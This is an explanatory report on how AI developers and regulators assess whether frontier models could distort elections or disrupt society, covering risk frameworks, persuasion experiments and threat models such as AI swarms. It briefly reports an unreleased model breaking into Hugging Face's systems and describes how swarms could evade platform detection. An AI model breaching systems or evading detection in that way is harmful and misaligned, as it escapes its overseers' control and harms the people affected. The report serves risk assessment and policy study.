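# Whether a frontier AI model could threaten elections or disrupt society, and how the risk is assessed before release

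## Elections, chatbots and the decision to release a model

The companies that build the most capable chatbots test each new model for dangers before releasing it. Much of that testing concerns weapons, hacking and loss of human control over the model. A smaller part examines whether the model could help someone distort an election or contribute to disruption across a whole society. Assessors often judge both outcomes unlikely, but that judgement depends on several estimates, including how persuasive a conversation can be and how close an election is likely to be.

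A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model that writes software and explains tax rules can also draft a campaign speech or argue with a voter for an hour, even though nobody built it specifically for politics. A recent example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Assessors therefore need to know whether a test result describes the underlying model or the product the public uses.

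### From finished training to release

Nobody fully knows what a newly trained model can do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, partly to meet new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It describes how the company assesses a trained model, starting with a list of risks and scenarios in which each could occur. Testers then run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability they cannot safely test directly. Some evaluations can rule out that a model has reached a danger level, but a worrying score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI also draws on outside evaluators and on experts who attack the model to find its failures (red-teaming). The company treats any one measurement of ability as a lower bound, because better prompting and tools may draw out more later.

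A developer can then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening conversations with automatic filters, or limiting who gets access. If the remaining danger, called the residual risk, exceeds the level that OpenAI accepts, the company does not release the model until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI makes these decisions internally. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a release needs, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) added that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns.

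At launch, the developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It contains judgements as well as scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty. After launch, the developer watches how people use the model to find and stop misuse, which is called post-release monitoring.

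Companies differ in how they assess election risks before release. OpenAI counts election interference as a form of harmful manipulation, but it believes that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand. In April 2025, it said it would stop assessing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate (Fortune, 2025). Google does test for this. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers harmful manipulation in a separate chapter, with threat models, a capability assessment and independent outside testing.

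### What the assessor is trying to protect

Election integrity has several parts, and a chatbot could damage one without affecting the others. Citizens must be able to register and vote, and they need accurate information about how to do both. They must be able to choose without deception or coercion. Officials must count the votes, and the public, including the losing side, must accept the result.

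In the United States, state and local offices maintain the voter registers, run postal voting, publish the deadlines and certify the results, and the rules differ across 50 states and thousands of smaller jurisdictions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out that a voter who receives an answer for the wrong state or year can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place. An outdated answer can therefore prevent someone from voting even if nobody intended to mislead them.

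People can reject an election result even when the votes were counted correctly. In an interview in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, said that US election security has improved vastly over the past couple of decades. He also said that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false claims about elections, and that AI is part of the problem. Meanwhile, the federal government has withdrawn much of the training and free security help it used to give those officials.

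Persuasion by itself does not undermine an election. Campaigns exist to change minds, and a chatbot that gives a voter good reasons to support a tax is doing what a leaflet or a neighbour might do. Deception means planting a false belief, whether about the date of the vote, a candidate's words or the identity of the speaker. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign that usually hides who runs it. It can deceive people even if every sentence it publishes is true, for example when one office poses as a thousand citizens. Interference acts on the election itself, for example by keeping voters away from the polls or tampering with the count.

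Neither the law nor company policy matches these distinctions exactly. Many political falsehoods are legal in the United States, while OpenAI, according to Fortune, restricts the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, which are both legal. Persuasion experiments are also hard to interpret, because they measure how far opinions move, and the size of the movement alone doesn't show whether accurate or invented arguments caused it.

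Widespread societal disruption means harm to the systems or institutions on which most people depend, such as electricity, payments, hospitals or courts. It differs from ordinary harm in scale. A false rumour that sets off withdrawals at every large bank in a country would count, while one that empties the cash machines of a single town would not. Disruption overlaps with elections when much of the public refuses to accept a result, but a model could also contribute to disruption outside elections.

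### How many people talk to chatbots

The harm a model could do through conversation depends on exposure, the share of people who encounter its persuasive or false material. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published that June, reports that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. A third used them in 2024, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), although Pew changed the wording of its question in between.

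For elections, these totals are too broad because only 13% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they get news from chatbots. The totals are also too narrow because six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, which reach people who never open a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports daily use by 34% of people aged 30 to 49 and 7% of those aged 65 and over. Older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones, so daily users probably make up a smaller share of voters than of adults.

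### How the worry entered release decisions

An early and well-known case is GPT-2, a program far weaker than any current chatbot that continued a given text with plausible sentences. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate fake posts on social media. It released a version only 8% of the full size. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI revised that stance and adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The full model came out nine months after the announcement. By then, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) had found minimal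 evidence of misuse, but it relied heavily on monitoring public forums and conceded that state-backed groups, the most likely to have both means and motive, are very hard to observe. The episode sparked debate, though *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended the tactic. ChatGPT then gave the public access to much better models, and as the 2024 elections approached, people feared a flood of cheap fabricated text, voices and video. OpenAI had adopted its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, which set up its Safety Advisory Group, and at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 it and other developers pledged to publish such frameworks.

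### Reading the experiments

The best evidence on persuasion comes from randomised experiments. Suppose a town is about to vote on whether to build a tram. Researchers recruit 10,000 voters and randomly invite half to discuss the tram with a chatbot that argues for it, and the other half to discuss cooking. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be similar in age, party and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ in their support for the tram, the cause is either the invitation to discuss it or chance differences between the groups.

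Afterwards 52% of the first group support the tram, against 48% of the second. The effect is 4 percentage points, or about 8% in relative terms (4 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.08). The margin of error is about 2 points either way. With only 500 people in each group, it would be about 6 points, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. For comparison with a real study, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, a gap of 11 percentage points. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples before readers saw them.

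Now suppose that only half of the people in the tram group opened the chat. The 4 points are still the average effect on everyone in that group, including the 2,500 who ignored the invitation. Researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect. If the invitation did nothing to those who ignored it, the conversation must have moved the others by twice as much:

intention-to-treat effect = share reached × effect on those reached

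4 points = 0.5 × 8 points

Comparing the people who opened the chat with the cooking group would be the wrong way to get the 8 points, because people who choose to talk about trams may have liked trams already, and the comparison would lose the benefit of assigning people by lottery. For elections, the intention-to-treat effect is often the more useful number, because no campaign can make everyone read its messages.

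Other studies ask voters for a rating instead of a yes or no, such as scoring the tram from 0 to 100. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. If it is 25 and the chat raises the average from 50 to 55, the effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. Measuring effects in standard deviations lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but the result does not convert directly into votes. A voter whose rating rises from 20 to 25 probably still votes against the tram, while one who moves from 48 to 53 may well switch.

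### The order of the steps

An assessor first decides how bad an outcome must be to count, since almost any tool can do some small political harm. They then work out how the model could lead to that outcome, including who would use it, for what, and what else those users would need, such as a way to reach readers. Next, they measure how far a conversation with the model shifts opinion and estimate the effect on the vote, allowing for how many voters are exposed, how much the effect fades before polling day and how close the race is. They also test the product as voters would use it, checking whether it answers their questions correctly and what it refuses to make. Finally, they check their estimates against real elections and detected cases of misuse.

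The developer then decides whether to release the model, and its choice of comparison can determine the outcome. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and rival models already make possible. In the case of GPT-2, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version that was already public, and OpenAI counted the small difference as a reason to release. Other groups had also replicated GPT-2, so withholding it would have achieved less. But the increase was considerably larger when measured against the version released in May, which had scored 6.07.

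## Deciding which harms are severe enough to count

A developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing and responding to severe risks, contains a short list of dangers that get the strictest checks. Testers usually examine each new model for these dangers before release, and the company sets a capability threshold for each danger, a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Ordinary usage rules and moderation cover other harms. OpenAI put political persuasion on its list in 2023, removed it in 2025, and included election interference in a separate document in 2026. For the last two changes, it cited a definition and new laws, not any new finding about elections.

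### Persuasion on a four-level scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four possible sources of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. It defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", without saying how many. OpenAI rated each danger Low, Medium, High or Critical. It could release a model if every rating was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and it could keep developing a model rated High, but not one rated Critical.

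The persuasion scale compared a model with the human effort it could replace. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes work, such as holding a long one-to-one conversation or producing a highly polished podcast. A model capable of persuasion this strong could produce it at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's content could achieve | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Almost no effect, because such articles are already very common |
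| Medium | Match an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person picked at random | Significant help for biased journalism, turnout campaigns and scams, similar to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

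The High level required a model to have "empirically comparable persuasive effectiveness" to a change agent, but OpenAI did not explain who would qualify as one. The leader of a mass movement might qualify. Because such leaders also rely on fame, organisation and trust earned over years, an experiment in which strangers chat with a model for ten minutes could hardly show that the model had matched them. Medium is much easier to test because researchers can compare how a model's article and a journalist's affect readers. The gap between the two levels is also so large that a model could argue better than nearly everyone a voter will ever meet and still rate Medium, which allowed release. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds were speculative.

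In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, barely Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three dangers. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had risen to Medium on persuasion by the following spring. None of these ratings prevented a release.

### The five criteria of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, with three tracked dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also defined severe harm more precisely, as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it had set this high threshold so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. To be tracked, a risk had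 to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew these criteria partly from Meta's published framework.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. It added that its framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't say which criteria they fail.

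OpenAI also created a second list, Research Categories, for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm and need further study. Nuclear and radiological weapons went onto this list, but persuasion did not. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

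The new version also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, which OpenAI said had played no part in running the process. Even if persuasion had stayed on the list, the public would no longer have learned whether a model had moved from Low to Medium.

### A distorted election under the five criteria

OpenAI has not published its reasoning for each criterion, so this analysis is an inference from the wording. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to spread persuasive falsehoods before a close national election, and the candidate who would otherwise have lost takes office.

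OpenAI's "plausible" criterion requires a causal pathway from the model to severe harm. The path from the model to a changed election result is easy to describe: the falsehoods reach enough voters, and some of them switch sides or stay at home. The path from the wrong winner to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is longer, because it runs through violence over the result or decisions the new government has not yet made. Disputed elections have led to mass violence before, so a pathway exists, but it depends on many other people's choices, which makes it arguable whether the criterion is met.

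The risk must be **measurable**, meaning that testers can measure abilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves opinions. But the same persuasive ability could decide one election and have no visible effect on another, depending on how many voters the material reaches and how close the race is. Because the link between the ability and the harm is loose, whether persuasion meets this criterion depends on how strictly one reads "closely".

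Severity is the criterion the election most clearly fails, at least on a literal reading. Citizens lose a government they chose, but OpenAI's definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and money. A bad result could still meet the threshold indirectly, through economic damage. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so a government whose policies reduced output by 1% for one year would cost over $300 billion. But honestly elected governments also make expensive mistakes, so an assessor would have to show that the rightful winner would have done better, which nobody can establish before a model's release.

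The fixed financial threshold of $200 billion also favours large countries. In a country that produces $400 billion a year, damage would have to equal half a year's output to reach it. A manipulated election there could ruin millions of lives without reaching that threshold.

The outcome must be **net new**, meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as its example. An outcome described only as "a distorted election" fails this test, because people distorted elections long before chatbots. However, OpenAI's wording also takes account of the scale, the cost and who causes the outcome. An operation that holds a million ten-minute conversations needs about 167,000 hours of talking, or a month's work for roughly 1,000 full-time staff. In 2021, a state or a wealthy party could have paid for this, but a person working alone with a small budget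 could not. With a capable chatbot, perhaps that person could, so the outcome probably passes when described this way. The existence of rival chatbots does not change this, because the comparison is with a time before ChatGPT.

A harm is **instantaneous or irremediable** if people feel it immediately or no feasible remedy exists. Persuasion usually works over weeks, so it is not instantaneous. A false message about polling hours on the morning of the vote comes closer. Courts can order recounts or a new vote, as Romania's constitutional court did in 2024, and voters can remove a government at the next election. But a court needs evidence, and a voter who was misled may never find out. If the winner takes control of the courts or rewrites the election rules, these remedies may disappear. A distorted election therefore fails this criterion unless it puts an end to fair elections, in which case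 it arguably passes.

A biological attack fits all five criteria far more easily. Releasing a pathogen causes deaths directly, and nobody can undo the release. The criteria suit harms like this, where a single act causes physical damage that people can count.

### The dispute over dropping persuasion

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia, a maker of tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that the company had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. Her objection applies to any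 single threshold for a whole population, because the average effect can be small while some groups are badly harmed.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of a risk just as their systems were approaching it. OpenAI's models had moved up a level on persuasion, to Medium, before the company stopped rating them on it. But the next level required a model to be as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country, so the ratings do not show that OpenAI removed a limit it was about to reach.

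The most detailed criticism came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that OpenAI could handle milder forms of persuasion outside the framework, and that it made sense to leave out harms that people can repair after they begin. But he argued that a much stronger model, able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, could also convince them that nothing was wrong, so they would not want to undo the harm even if a remedy existed. He also argued that society could not deal with such a model even with advance warning, and that a preparedness framework should track dangers long before they become serious.

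This is a good argument for continuing to measure persuasion, because the measurements could show when a model is approaching that level. It is weaker as a claim about elections with present models, because voters in a free country also hear from opposing parties, journalists, relatives and other chatbots, and these sources can challenge what one chatbot told them. Mowshowitz thought the requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm was the only technical explanation for the exclusion. OpenAI's high bar for severity is at least as likely to be the reason, since the company cited its definition of severe harm when explaining the exclusion.

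An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the decision anonymously in Fortune. He thought it reasonable to address disinformation through the terms of service because persuasion is difficult to test before release. He also called the category more amorphous and ambivalent than a chemical or biological attack. As an example of this ambivalence, Goldman and Kahn cited a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed. A developer cannot remove a model's ability to persuade without losing such uses.

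An advantage of usage rules is that they apply to what a customer is doing. Under a rule against political campaigning, OpenAI can close the account of someone running an influence operation, whatever the individual messages say. But the company must first detect the operation, and it can do so only on its own services. Rules for customers also don't help if the model itself misleads ordinary users who ask about an election. The Model Spec is meant to prevent that, but someone still has to test whether models follow it. The difficulty of testing is a reason to treat the results with caution, but OpenAI could have put persuasion in its Research Categories, which were for abilities that needed more study before anyone could measure them rigorously. The difficulty of testing therefore explains why persuasion had no firm threshold better than it explains why OpenAI left it off both lists.

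### How European law brought the category back

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines severity much more broadly. It covers systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition requires no deaths or minimum financial loss, so a distorted national election fits it much more easily than it fits OpenAI's.

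The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets out what developers should test in more detail than the Act does. While experts were drafting the code, some members of the European Parliament complained that testing for disinformation and threats to democracy had become voluntary, as Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025. The final code, published that July, requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

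The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

California's law is much narrower. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several specific things:

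- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law does not cover persuading or deceiving voters, even through a months-long campaign of false messages that badly distorts the vote. It could cover a model that attacked an election office's computers on its own, but only if the incident also reached the threshold for casualties or property damage.

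### Election interference in OpenAI's 2026 framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines the European list of risks with a numerical threshold close to California's. It defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including the use of a model for influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns that manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

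The numerical threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. This is far lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework, where the financial figure is at least 200 times higher. Most distorted elections would still fall below it, because they involve many small acts and few direct deaths. However, OpenAI says that systemic risks *include* those that reach this threshold, so the wording does not exclude other severe harms. If it did, listing election interference would make little sense.

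OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a risk but has not set a threshold for it. For cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes three tiers of increasing danger, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. For manipulation, it has only a short paragraph calling its approach exploratory and at an early stage, and restating its preference for monitoring after release. An outsider therefore cannot say what result would show that an OpenAI model had become too manipulative.

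OpenAI counts election interference as a systemic risk in the document it wrote for regulators. When it announced that document, the company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, but the framework has no separate category for election interference.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Unlike OpenAI, it set a threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. The current definition is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. A model reaches the level if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in settings Google has identified as high-stakes, and this would reasonably lead to additional expected harm "at severe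 scale".

This definition is demanding because a model must change people's behaviour as well as their opinions, and the change must be large and repeatable. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the existence of rival chatbots does not reduce the harm counted. But Google never quantifies "severe", and its definition does not mention elections. Its assessors must decide for themselves whether a shift in votes is severe enough. This gives them more discretion than OpenAI's measure based on deaths and dollars would, but it also makes their decision harder to check.

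Google describes the level as exploratory and says it may change substantially. The 2026 version also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these for weapons of mass destruction and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not yet for manipulation, so a model that could do moderate damage to a local election, for example, would not cross any threshold.

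Google also considers how quickly the harm would happen, but uses this differently from OpenAI. It says that manipulation causes harm at a lower "velocity" and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so developers need not adopt very costly measures to prevent theft of the model. It still tests whether a model can manipulate people before releasing it. Slow harm is a sensible reason for lighter security because defenders have time to respond, but they can respond only if someone has noticed the danger.

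### Other developers

When Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI in 2025, he noted that similar frameworks at other companies had no persuasion category either. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The August 2025 framework from xAI, the maker of Grok, covered loss of control and malicious use, chiefly for weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's December 2025 framework for complying with the California law covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

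The European code adds an obligation that does not appear in these documents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. All four therefore committed to assessing harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on systemic risk.

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have also kept the category. Their assessment of frontier risks (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes persuasion and manipulation among its five main dimensions, alongside cyber offence.

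OpenAI's criteria may change again. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It explained that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023. An unreleased model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These concerns were about cyberattacks, and nothing in the announcement suggested that persuasion would return to the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity to the company's next model. OpenAI appears not to have published a revised framework by early December.

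## Tracing the routes from a chatbot to an election result

Once assessors decide that a distorted election is severe enough to count, they must work out how a chatbot could cause one. They usually do this with a threat model, which sets out who would do the harm, what they would use the chatbot for, and each step that must succeed for the harm to occur.

Separating the steps is useful because a worrying ability is usually only one of them. Take a chatbot that sometimes gives wrong voting instructions. A voter has to ask it about voting, receive a wrong answer, believe it, and miss the vote as a result. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose that 7% of these people get a wrong answer about how to vote, and that a tenth of those lose their vote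 because of it:

0.08 × 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.00056

About 56 adults in every 100,000 would lose their vote. Only the first number comes from a survey. The last number is the hardest to measure, because people who missed a deadline may never learn that the chatbot was wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. If the people who ask chatbots about voting are mostly first-time voters, they may be worse than average at spotting mistakes, so a figure for all voters would underestimate their chance of being misled. People who want to cause harm can also try again. An operation with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and an inexpensive model lowers the cost of each attempt. An unlikely step is therefore reassuring only if people can't easily bypass it or retry until it succeeds.

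### Changed results, lost votes and lost trust

The 56 lost votes might not affect who wins. If these people would have split evenly between the two candidates, the losses cancel out. If 60% would have voted for the same candidate, that candidate loses a net 11 votes per 100,000 adults, which matters only in an extremely close race. To show that a chatbot could change a result, an assessor needs to know how many people it misleads, which side loses more votes, and how close the race is.

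Preventing people from voting is a harm even when each side loses the same number of votes, and it is easier to measure than changing how they vote. American states record who voted, though not how, so researchers can send a message to a random group and compare its turnout with everyone else's. Without such a comparison, a message's effect is hard to judge. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, automated phone calls in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice urged people to "save your vote" for the general election. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), the audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Biden won the primary, but his victory doesn't show how many people the calls kept at home.

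An audit can show that the count was right, but only surveys can show whether the losing side trusts it. Assessors also need to watch what people do, such as threatening election workers or refusing to certify results. A calm week after a clear win is weak evidence about how the public would react to a race decided by a few hundred votes. Huseman (2026) reports in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized* that, after the November 2026 midterms, experts said decisive margins had helped keep election day free of the interference President Trump had threatened.

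### Campaigns and foreign states as persuaders

In the most familiar route, a campaign or a foreign government uses a chatbot to change voters' minds. Leaflets and television advertisements give everyone much the same message, but a chatbot can answer each voter's objections in any major language and at any hour. Until recently, answering objections one voter at a time required human canvassers, who are expensive.

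Voters must then talk to the chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that a message persuades only if people both receive it and accept it. Most persuasion experiments pay participants to discuss politics with a chatbot, which guarantees that they receive the message. A real campaign has to find people willing to have the conversation, and many people avoid political content when they can. Those who do want to talk politics tend to be the most engaged, and their opinions are the hardest to change. Getting persuadable voters into a conversation is therefore the step most likely to fail. It is even harder for a foreign state, which usually has to hide its identity, than for a domestic campaign, which can openly offer a chatbot on its website and already has a list of supporters to contact.

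Some foreign operations may aim to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed two Clemson University researchers who had tracked invented Russian stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of the conversation about him on the social network X. The researchers think the stories were meant to shift the conversation, partly because politicians may mistake it for public opinion. An experiment that measures only changes in voters' beliefs would miss this effect.

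### Harm from the method and harm from the result

A campaign can persuade people without harming them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between process harm, which comes from the method of persuasion, and outcome harm, which comes from its results. Manipulation causes process harm because it exploits people's biases or misrepresents the facts, which damages their ability to decide for themselves, regardless of what they end up doing. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, so it causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone may follow good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

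This distinction is especially useful in politics, where people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. A candidate's supporters will not accept that her victory was a harm, but they might agree that it was wrong to accuse her opponent of an invented crime. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because most people agree that manipulation is wrong. They also argue that developers can act on process more easily, because outcomes have many other causes, and that preventing manipulation prevents some bad outcomes too. A tester can look for fearmongering or false claims of expertise in a model's conversations without waiting for an election.

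But process is an incomplete guide. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline by mistake is not trying to persuade anyone, yet the voter may still miss the chance to vote. Judging by process alone also treats a lie that changes nobody's vote as being as bad as one that decides an election. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two forms of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and also shame a client about their body.

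Google's threshold requires severe harm, so a model that often used manipulative tactics in tests could still fall below it if the tactics rarely worked.

### The argument about AI swarms

People also judge an idea by how many others seem to hold it. Someone who controls thousands of fake accounts can exploit this without having a long conversation with anybody. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article that the journal *Science* published in 2026, warn that AI could make such operations far more effective. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that:

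- keep lasting identities and memories;
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to people and to the platform;
- need little human oversight;
- can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts tend to repeat the same material on a schedule. Platforms detect them by looking for accounts that behave too similarly, since independent people rarely post the same things at the same times. The accounts in a swarm could each write in a different style and post at different times, which would make this detection much less effective. They could also try many versions of a message and spread the ones that get the best response.

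*AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), UBC Science's announcement of the article, quotes Schroeder describing the danger as "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale". Agreement among a thousand people is good evidence for a view if they reached it independently, but a thousand accounts run from one office provide no more evidence than one person. A reader who cannot tell the difference gives the view far too much weight and may repeat it to friends who trust them.

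The main reason for doubt is that earlier operations reached few people. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that its human staff faced. But better and cheaper posts don't necessarily reach more people. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

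It is also unclear whether anyone has built a full swarm. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay by Marcus and two of his co-authors on the *Science* article, points to leaked documents about GoLaxy, which describe an AI system for profiling people and running invented personas. The documents are evidence of an attempt to influence people on an industrial scale, but they do not show that the system changed anyone's mind. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale.

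Developers have begun to test for this ability. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence operation and could not manage a network of personas effectively. The version with full safety training refused from the start. Anthropic has released more capable models since these tests in April 2026, so the finding about ability may be out of date. The refusals protect voters only from people who use that model, and those people can instead download and modify an openly released one.

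The case that swarms are cheap and hard to detect is therefore much stronger than the case that they change votes. Schroeder and colleagues call their routes to harm conditional and expect smaller effects where platforms do less to reward coordinated posting. The weakest step is reaching real people who are open to changing their minds. That difficulty doesn't protect against a swarm meant to spread distrust, because its operators may even welcome exposure, which teaches people to doubt that anyone online is real.

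### Wrong instructions without an attacker

This route starts when an ordinary voter asks a chatbot a question about voting. A chatbot is more convenient than a search engine, but it gives one fluent answer instead of a list of websites, so the voter has less reason to open the election office's own page. If the answer is wrong, the voter must then act on it without noticing the mistake. This step is the most likely to fail, because official postcards, campaign reminders and relatives all give the voter a chance to notice in time.

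These protections do not work equally well for everyone. Bode and Groome report that answers about the logistics of voting were mostly accurate, but consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If one language group makes more mistakes and also leans towards one party, the lost votes no longer cancel out between parties.

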